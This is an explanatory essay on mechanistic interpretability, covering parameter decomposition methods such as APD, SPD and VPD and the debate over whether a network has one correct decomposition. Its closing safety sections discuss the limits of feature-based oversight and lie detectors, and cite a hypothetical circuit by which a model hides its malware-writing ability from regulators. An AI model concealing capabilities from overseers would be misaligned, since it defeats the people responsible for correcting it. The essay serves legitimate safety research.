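The three properties come from the principle of minimum description length, the idea that the shortest description of the data is the best. A description of how a network handled an input has to name the components the network needed and specify what each contains. Naming one of 1,024 components takes 10 bits, so using fewer components shortens the description, and so does making each one simpler. Braun and colleagues reject a neuron-by-neuron account as unnecessarily long, though it would also be accurate.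 They think a decomposition with all three properties would deserve to be called the network's underlying mechanisms.

This is the most explicit current attempt to say what would make one decomposition correct. The principle doesn't guarantee a unique answer, because two descriptions can be equally short and their length depends on how one measures simplicity.

### From attributions to random ablations

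Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, trains the components as follows:

1. For each input, it estimates from gradients how much each component contributed to the output.
2. It adds up the components with the largest estimates and runs the network with only those weights.
3. It adjusts the components so that this output moves closer to the original network's, while their full sum moves closer to the original weights.
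4. A further penalty favours components with low rank that occupy few layers.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on a toy network that stores five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. APD found one component per feature. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the corresponding columns of the weight matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components. In another network, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function.

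The researchers chose the known answers in these tests partly by the criteria they were testing. They took one matrix per feature as the "ground truth" for the pentagon network because these matrices add up to the weights, have rank one and are needed only when their feature is present. The results are good evidence that APD can find a split that meets the criteria, but weaker evidence that the criteria identify mechanisms. In some experiments, the researchers trained some internal activations to match the original network's, because APD might otherwise have produced the same outputs by different computations.

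APD also needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings, which is why Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call it impractical in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Their replacement, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents and trains a second network to predict which ones matter on each input. SPD then removes random amounts of the subcomponents predicted not to matter and checks whether the output stays the same. They report that SPD avoids the shrinkage and recovers the known mechanisms of toy models better than APD does.

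*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an alternative to SPD called Local Loss Landscape Decomposition. It also looks for sparsely used directions among the weights, but it reconstructs gradients instead of the weights. A gradient records how a small change to each weight would affect the result. Researchers who agree on decomposing the weight space can therefore still disagree about what the parts should reconstruct.

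### An adversary that chooses the ablations

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends SPD to a complete language model with a new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD requires the model's output to stay about the same when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed, not just when all of them are.

For example, suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as important. The same requirement rules out a lookup table, in which each input has its own component. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3. It could be split into a component of 3 for the first input, another 3 for the second, and a remainder of −3, which add up to 3. Keeping only that input's component gives the right answer each time. But if the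 second component is left half on during the first input, the layer multiplies by 4.5, and the decomposition fails the test.

The algorithm has five main steps:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, which it tries to keep small.
2. A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token.
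3. Each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.
4. One set of values for r is random. An adversary chooses another set by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible.
5. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances so that the output survives both kinds of ablation with as little total importance as possible.

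The full loss is

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

where the βs set the weight of each term. The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from combining two unrelated jobs. Up to a constant factor, a subcomponent that is fully important on n tokens in a batch incurs a penalty of n log₂(1 + n). One that matters on eight tokens costs about 25.4, while two that matter on four tokens each cost 18.6 together. Splitting the jobs is therefore cheaper.

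### What the method found in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a large text dataset. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents for its 24 weight matrices, excluding the embeddings, but the trained decomposition used only about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token, or fewer than nine per matrix.

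Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. One responds to forms of "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Others work across attention heads, including a pair that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention. If these subcomponents are the right units for analysing the network, then the attention heads its designers built in are the wrong ones.

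VPD also depended less on its training conditions than transcoders did. When the researchers changed whether each transcoder received clean activations or ones with errors from earlier replacements, the loss added to the model grew by a factor of 3 to 20. With VPD, the added loss stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42. The best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but their dependence on them suggests that they had learned to compensate for each other's errors.

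Using only the important subcomponents raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training. With random ablations the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training.

The adversarial results were worse. The ablated model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and by 40.2 after 320 steps, where 0 means identical predictions. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and the decomposition doesn't meet its own strict criterion.

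Bushnaq and colleagues don't think it should meet the criterion completely. In a network with superposition, circuits that aren't in use still produce a little noise. If 50 of them each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01, the total is zero. An adversary that removes only the negative ones raises the total to 0.5, although no single circuit was doing anything important. They suggest setting the required robustness according to which ablations someone might realistically want to make. This is sensible, but it makes the boundary between important and unimportant parts depend partly on the user's purpose.

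They also tried editing the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional method trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also picked a task that seemed to have its own subcomponents.

### Stable in number but not in direction

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the result depends on how many subcomponents are available. They trained versions with half, twice and four times the original number, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 in all of them. (They counted use differently for the figure of 10,000.) By contrast, the number of transcoder latents in use rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that VPD avoids the endless splitting seen in SAEs.

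They also report that only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one match in the largest, while 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one match in a larger transcoder. This comparison is less convincing because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and a subcomponent with no match also counts as not splitting.

Missing matches are a real possibility, because VPD runs that differ only in their seed don't agree closely either. For five seeds, the researchers found the most similar counterpart of each unit in another run and averaged the similarities:

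| Units compared across seeds | Average similarity |
| --- | --- |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| Ordinary transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| Ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
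| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

Whole subcomponents score lower partly because both of their directions must match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions, so a similarity of 0.8 in each direction would give only 0.64 for the whole subcomponent. The scores are still well above those of untrained subcomponents, which were 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents.

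Some of the disagreement may be harmless. If a mechanism reads from a plane, as the circles in modular addition do, many pairs of directions describe it equally well. Different seeds could then find different rank-one pieces of the same component. Combining the pieces into groups should remove such differences, but grouping raised the similarity only to 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so this result isn't decisive. Training may also have stopped at different local optima, as it does with SAEs.

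Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They consider it quite possible that a network has "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all mechanistically faithful, rather than a single set of true mechanisms. This is a large concession on whether there is one correct decomposition, because they designed their method to find the network's own parts. It returned a stable number of parts but not the same parts, and they don't assume that a better version would return the same ones.

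### What the criteria leave open

The coefficient on total importance is one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, reconstruction collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Between these extremes, raising it makes the description shorter but less accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could instead provide a range of descriptions, from short and rough to long and accurate. These could all belong to one decomposition and differ only in their level of detail.

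Rank leaves more freedom. VPD fixes it at one during training and groups the subcomponents afterwards, with a setting, α, for how much a component's size counts in the description length. Suppose there are 1,024 groups, and two equally common subcomponents are each needed in 80% of the cases where the other is needed. By the researchers' approximate rule, merging them shortens the description if

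α < (0.8/0.2) × (log₂ 1,024)/2 = 20

With α at 10 they are one component, and with α at 30 they are two. Nothing in the network determines α.

The decomposition also depends on the data, because a subcomponent can be important on some inputs and unimportant on others. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on a subset of its data to save computation. This would find the parts relevant to that subset, which may differ from the parts found on the whole dataset.

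Finally, researchers have to decide which ablations to allow. VPD doesn't require them to choose a replacement activation, as patching does, but it scales weights towards zero. A component that contributes the same amount on every input can therefore count as important, as it would under zero ablation. The adversary in the evaluation must also use the same values of r for every text in a batch, which stops it from exploiting the noise on a single input.

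Even the strictest version of the test wouldn't settle cases of redundancy. If components X and Y can each supply the right name, one can mark X as important and Y as removable, or the reverse. Both labellings pass the test, and each marks only one component as important. The components would be the same either way, so this affects the explanation of how the network handles a particular input more than the list of components.

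Sparse use also doesn't establish near-decomposability. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any given input, and the average of 205 active subcomponents supports this for their model. But Simon's condition concerns how strongly parts interact, and the active subcomponents could still interact strongly with each other. A preliminary study of their interactions inside MLP neurons was encouraging, but the researchers say it is far from definitive. They also acknowledge that their attribution graphs track influence between subcomponents without explaining how the subcomponents jointly compute the output.

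### Training a network to have separable parts

Researchers can train a network to have separable parts instead of looking for them in an ordinary one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

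Sparse weights make the choice of coordinates less arbitrary. A layer that multiplies x by 3 and y by 1 has two zero weights in its matrix. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), which has none. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore favours treating neurons as the units.

The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. For example, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark takes nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second neuron to copy its type.

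Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The full model did make this mistake without any ablation, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the two kinds of model work alike, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

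*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own, but that this isn't true of ordinary models.

These results show that networks can have clearer parts, but because the training changed the network, they don't show that ordinary networks have the same parts in a less visible form. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps called bridges between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. The bridges let researchers use the sparse model's parts to control the ordinary one, but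 both the sparse model and the bridges were trained to make the two models correspond.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several neurons that also had other roles, especially on harder tasks.

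The main approaches to finding parts in an existing network make different assumptions about its modularity:

| Approach | Proposed parts | What it assumes about modularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | Single neurons | The units that the designers built in are also the units of function |
| SAEs | Directions in a layer's activations | Few directions are active at once, whether or not the computation is modular |
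| Transcoders | Latents that read from one layer and write to one or more | Each MLP layer's work divides into many simple functions, with few active at once |
| Causal abstraction | Variables of a proposed algorithm | Each variable has a counterpart that one can change while holding the others fixed |
| Parameter decomposition | Vectors that add up to the weights | Each input needs few of the vectors, and one can remove the rest in any combination |

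## The arguments for one decomposition and for many

The researchers who developed VPD set out to find a network's own parts, but came to think that a network may well have many equally good decompositions. If a trained network has one correct set of parts, then their method needs more work. But several philosophers of science argue that researchers shouldn't have expected a single set.

### Networks as compiled programs

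The argument for one decomposition usually starts from a comparison between a neural network and a compiled program. Olah supports the comparison by arguing that nobody can understand a function with many inputs case by case, since even 100 yes-or-no inputs give 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰. A programmer can still understand a program that takes 100 such inputs, because the code is a short description of what it does in every case. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour on every input. But researchers can't read the weights without knowing what the activations stand for, so Olah concludes that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task of interpretability.

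Olah also gives a reason to expect variables to be easy to separate. Programs usually keep one thing in each byte of memory, partly because processors handle bytes efficiently. He suggests that steps such as the ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, similarly encourage networks to keep one feature per neuron, though polysemantic neurons show that this often fails. If he is right, some divisions between variables come from how the network works and not from the interests of the person studying it. Sharkey and colleagues need such divisions to exist for their aim of "carving neural networks at their joints".

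The comparison's main weakness is still that nobody chose a network's variables. Even an ordinary program's compiled version doesn't determine its source code. A compiler may turn x + x and 2 × x into the same instruction, and someone who has only the instruction can't tell which expression the programmer wrote. Olah also says that a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it, and critics of a single decomposition have built on the same idea.

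### Predicting what happens on new inputs

Another argument for one decomposition is that only the network's actual mechanism will predict its behaviour on inputs unlike those already studied. For example, a network that draws animals on request might have early layers that turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and later layers that draw whatever these numbers specify. An SAE trained on the later layers might learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". These latents could describe every drawing in the dataset. But if someone sets the numbers to suit a unicorn, the network will draw a unicorn, even if it has never seen one. Only the account based on the fifty numbers predicts this.

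The example may be unfair to SAEs trained on language models. The drawing network does the same job on every input, while a language model does thousands of different jobs, but only a few of them on any one input. An SAE with a limited dictionary might not have room for a thousand animals as well as everything else, so it might learn the fifty numbers instead. But the features it learned would still depend on the size of the dictionary.

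In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a more general version of the argument. They claim that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", the ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They call a researcher's explanation "explanatorily faithful" if the activations it predicts closely match the network's own at every layer, not only at the output.

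To defend this, they use the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made for scientific theories. The argument is that successful theories are probably close to the truth, because otherwise their accurate predictions about new phenomena would be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply it twice:

1. A network that makes accurate predictions on new data is like a successful theory. Its success would be a miracle if its internal variables corresponded to nothing in the world, so there is something real for researchers to find.
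2. If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm it, this success would also be a miracle unless the explanation were close to the ur-explanation.

They consider the account of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues an example of such an explanation.

This is a good argument that networks that generalise contain real structure, but a much weaker one that the ur-explanation is unique, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude from it. New inputs can rule out the list of animals, but they can't show which of two accounts is correct when each translates exactly into the other. The equality algorithm, for example, can use either B₁ and B₂ or D₁ and D₂ as its variables, and both versions carry the same information and give the same output on every possible input.

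Matching the activations also can't be the only requirement for a good explanation. A complete record of the network's arithmetic matches them perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But two accounts can be equally concise, and how illuminating each one is depends partly on the reader.

They also discuss the idea that all sufficiently large networks learn the same concepts, at least if they train on similar data or tasks. They connect this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks get larger and predict better. If so, the concepts are probably not accidents of one training run, but there could still be more than one way to divide the representations into units. Even if two networks had identical activations, researchers would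 have to choose between the same decompositions in both, because the point (3, 1) has the same two decompositions wherever it occurs.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, by a group of mostly philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, rejects what it calls the assumption of "the One True Decomposition". Its main argument comes from biology, where mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuroscientist who studies a group of brain cells can treat the firing of one cell as a simple event. Another can explain how ion channels in the cell's membrane open and close to make it fire. Both have described a mechanism, and neither level is more real than the other. Which level matters more depends on the researcher's goal.

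The paper applies this to neural networks. One decomposition may be best for controlling a model's output, and others for understanding how the model generalises or for detecting deception. The paper therefore recommends explanatory pluralism, and says researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, feature splitting isn't necessarily a problem. It looks like one because researchers assume there is a correct level of detail that they have failed to find. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, takes a similar position. It sorts interpretability research by the kind of unit researchers intervene on, and recommends choosing the unit to suit the goals of the study.

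But levels of mechanism are compatible with a single decomposition. The cell and its ion channels fit into one diagram, with the channels drawn inside the cell. A defender of one decomposition can say that features such as "animal" and "greyhound" likewise fit into one hierarchy.

Pluralism needs cases where the boundaries of two divisions cut across each other, so that neither division fits inside the other. Philosophers' accounts of the gene are better examples than ion channels, because the gene for a trait can lie at an enhancer that is not part of the gene for the product. The two decompositions of (3, 1) also cut across each other.

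### Is a feature's meaning its use?

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions. He doubts the stronger claim that everything a network computes with is a direction with a single meaning that people can understand. If that stronger claim were true, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely.

One of his objections is that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, an idea he adapts from Wittgenstein. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, he found SAE latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at the texts that activated these latents most across the whole dataset, many seemed to have a much more specific role. A researcher who named the latents after those texts would have missed what they did in the grammar circuit.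 Some variables may have no meaning outside their circuit. For example, a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output.

One reply is that a variable can have several uses and still be one variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* relates the two senses of "feature" to what philosophers call the vehicle of a representation (the internal item) and its content (the property it represents). Smith's latents show that the content can change with context, but not that the vehicle does, so there could still be one correct list of directions even if none had a fixed label.

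The reply only partly succeeds, because researchers also need to know how the network uses its activations to tell the vehicles apart. Two later neurons can suggest different divisions of the same activations.

Smith's other main objection, based on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that knowledge may be implicit in a network without being represented anywhere in it. The chess program AlphaZero, for instance, may choose one move over another after searching through a huge number of possible continuations. The choice results from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be represented anywhere in the system. Even a perfect list of features would then leave the reason out. This objection is to the list's completeness, so it would hold even if the list were unique.

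Nobody has yet shown how common this is in language models. A commenter on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* pointed out that current methods probably can't distinguish a network where the hypothesis is false from one where it is true but people can't understand the features.

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

One of the researchers who analysed modular addition later used a simpler example to argue that different descriptions of the same layer can all be useful. A model looks at pictures of eggs and cubes, each red or blue, and has to name the type: "regg" for a red egg, "blegg" for a blue one, and "rube" or "blube" for a cube. Suppose that one layer stores colour as −1 for red and 1 for blue, and shape as −1 for an egg and 1 for a cube. The next layer reads these two numbers and chooses the word. With twenty pictures to explain, a researcher could describe the layer in at least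 three ways:

| Features | What they stand for | What they are good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Colour and shape | Predicting and editing the computation |
| 4 | The four types of object | Testing the model type by type |
| 20 | The individual pictures | Checking every known case, or describing memorised facts |

The description with two features is the most economical. Adding (2, 0) to the activations changes the colour from red to blue, which turns a regg at (−1, −1) into a blegg at (1, −1) and a rube at (−1, 1) into a blube at (1, 1). In the description with four features, these are two unrelated facts. The two features also predict activations for combinations the researcher hasn't seen. If the twenty pictures included no blue eggs, a list of types would have no entry for them, but colour and shape would still predict the activation (1, −1).

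The four types are more useful for a tester. Programmers often divide inputs into groups that a program should treat alike, then test each group. If the model treats all reggs alike, the tester needs to check only four cases instead of every picture. A feature for each picture would usually be a poor explanation, but it might be the right level of detail for facts that a model has memorised, such as celebrities' birth dates.

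The example supports the view that more than one description can be useful. It doesn't show that the three descriptions are equally good accounts of how the model works, because we assumed that the next layer reads colour and shape. Given that assumption, colour and shape are the variables the model computes with at this layer, and the types are groups of inputs.

The types may still be real variables elsewhere. If c is the colour and s the shape, a neuron in the next layer that computes ReLU(c + s − 1) is active only for blue cubes. So the same model could use two features in one layer and four in the next. The choice is also less clear if the layer stores other properties that affect the answer. For instance, if blue eggs are often furry, "blegg" may be a better summary of the activations than colour and shape alone.

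### When the question stays the same

Pluralism explains why different questions call for different units, but it is less good at explaining why one question can get incompatible answers. Researchers kept the question fixed when they found thousands of valid explanations of a tiny XOR network, and when they trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. If someone wants to know which features a layer uses and gets a different list from each seed, telling her that the right list depends on her purpose doesn't help, because her purpose was the same each time.

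A pluralist could deny that such answers are incompatible. In the three-neuron XOR network, it is true both that the output neuron computes "r or s" and that it computes "p and q". The two descriptions conflict only if someone adds that one of them is *the* algorithm. This seems right, but it means that the reasonable question of which algorithm the network implements has no answer. That is a stronger claim than that different questions have different answers.

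This defence fails when the accounts make conflicting predictions. The cross-layer transcoder that showed a one-step circuit in a two-step network gave the wrong prediction for removing the connection between the layers, and that prediction is wrong whatever purpose the explanation serves. Researchers also can't judge an explanation only by whether interventions based on it succeed. Wu and colleagues tested a network that could not have been using cosets and still got the results that the coset account predicts.

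Pluralists must therefore require an explanation to be correct before they ask whether it is useful. The definition of explanatory pluralism already includes this requirement. But pluralists still have to say what makes a decomposition correct, just as defenders of a single decomposition do.

### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests a position between the two. Dennett was mainly interested in whether beliefs are real, but his answer applies to patterns in general. A pattern is real if it can be used to describe the data more briefly than a complete list would, even after allowing for the pattern's errors. Several different patterns in the same data can pass this test.

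Suppose a row of 1,000 pixels is mostly black and white stripes of equal width, with some errors. Listing the color of every pixel takes 1,000 bits, and giving the position of one pixel takes about 10.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Pixels it gets wrong | Total bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of every pixel | – | 0 | 1,000 |
| Regular stripes | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Stripes with a more complicated rule | 80 | 4 | 120 |
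| All black | 5 | 500 | 5,005 |

The stripes are a real pattern, since using them makes the description much shorter, and "all black" is a bad description for everyone. But nothing in the data makes either of the two striped descriptions the true one. The choice between them depends on whether someone wants a simple rule, which favors the regular stripes, or fewer errors, which favors the other description.

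On this view, one decomposition can be objectively better than another without being the only correct one. In the networks that multiply modulo p, for example, the frequencies suited to multiplication give a far shorter description than those suited to addition, although both descriptions are exact. But the two splits of the weight matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) were equally good when all four inputs were equally common. Being a feature could also be a matter of degree. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes a similar proposal by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who give four criteria for treating a language model's representation as a belief and say that a representation can meet them to varying degrees.

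This approach has two difficulties. First, the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. In a language with a single word for "starts with S, except for 'snake'", a latent with that gap would be as simple to describe as one without it. The choice of language matters little when one description takes 120 bits and another 5,005, but it can easily decide between descriptions of similar length. Second, the result depends on what the description has to cover. To rule out the one-step circuit, researchers would need to include the effects of interventions in the data, and they would have to choose which interventions to use.

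### Checking every feature for danger

The disagreement has practical consequences for AI safety. One proposed strategy, sometimes called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. Smith notes that Elhage and colleagues suggested this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) say that extracting features with SAEs, if it succeeds, is one of the most promising routes to human oversight of AI.

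This strategy needs a complete list. Suppose a dictionary contains a random 90% of a model's features, and ten of the model's features are dangerous. The dictionary has only about a 35% chance of containing all ten, although it almost certainly contains at least one. The real odds could be worse, because dangerous features may be rare, and SAEs often miss rare features. After training an SAE with 34 million latents, Anthropic speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features than that.

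Completeness wouldn't be enough if the dictionary had the wrong units. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when its activations are large in the direction (1, 1). A dictionary of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is complete, because it can reconstruct every activation exactly. But each latent may look harmless on its own, so a researcher who checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong. If several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, researchers who rely on enumerative safety need a reason to trust the one they checked. Enumerative safety also works only if the danger is a feature. A goal that a model pursues without representing it anywhere, as a bacterium pursues survival, wouldn't be in any dictionary.

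Detecting one kind of behaviour is much less demanding. A classifier that reads the direction (1, 1) can flag the behaviour even if (1, 1) is not a basic unit and the model's other features are unknown. Many decompositions are therefore good enough for researchers who only want to find examples of worrying behaviour, but guaranteeing that none exists requires something much closer to canonical units.

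Detection still depends on some of the same issues. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes classifiers trained to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true, as a step towards detecting lies. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these classifiers didn't generalise well. They also argued that information in a model's activations counts as a belief only if the model uses it. Knowing the mechanism would help with both problems.

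Someone also has to decide what to detect. The paper describes three hypothetical circuits that conceal information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care instead. A standard method might label all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism, although a developer would want to remove only the first. Whether they count as one unit or three depends on what the detector is for.

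### Judging methods by their usefulness

Since 2025, some researchers have put less effort into finding a network's true parts and more into methods that help with particular tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but by mid-2025 he had given up that hope and considered SAEs overrated. On practical tasks such as detecting lies, SAEs had generally done no better than simpler methods. His team turned to specific safety problems and began to judge methods by their results on test tasks. Others have continued with the more ambitious project, and VPD and Cammarata's case for neurons both appeared in 2026.

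Part of the disagreement is about why complete explanations have been so hard to find. Researchers who try to account for 99% of a model's performance on a task often have to include a large part of the model in the circuit. Some think this is because the methods are still primitive. Others think the models are messy and no small set of parts could account for that much of the performance. The second group can still expect interpretability to be useful if a partial explanation is good enough for the purpose.

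A practical test lets researchers choose a decomposition without first settling whether it is the only correct one. If two dictionaries both detect a behaviour reliably, an engineer can use either. But researchers can measure usefulness only in situations they can set up. For example, they can test a lie detector on questions whose answers they know, but they may need it most on questions whose answers they can't check. To trust the detector there, they need some reason to think that the same mechanism produces the model's lies in both situations, and good results on the test questions can't establish that alone.
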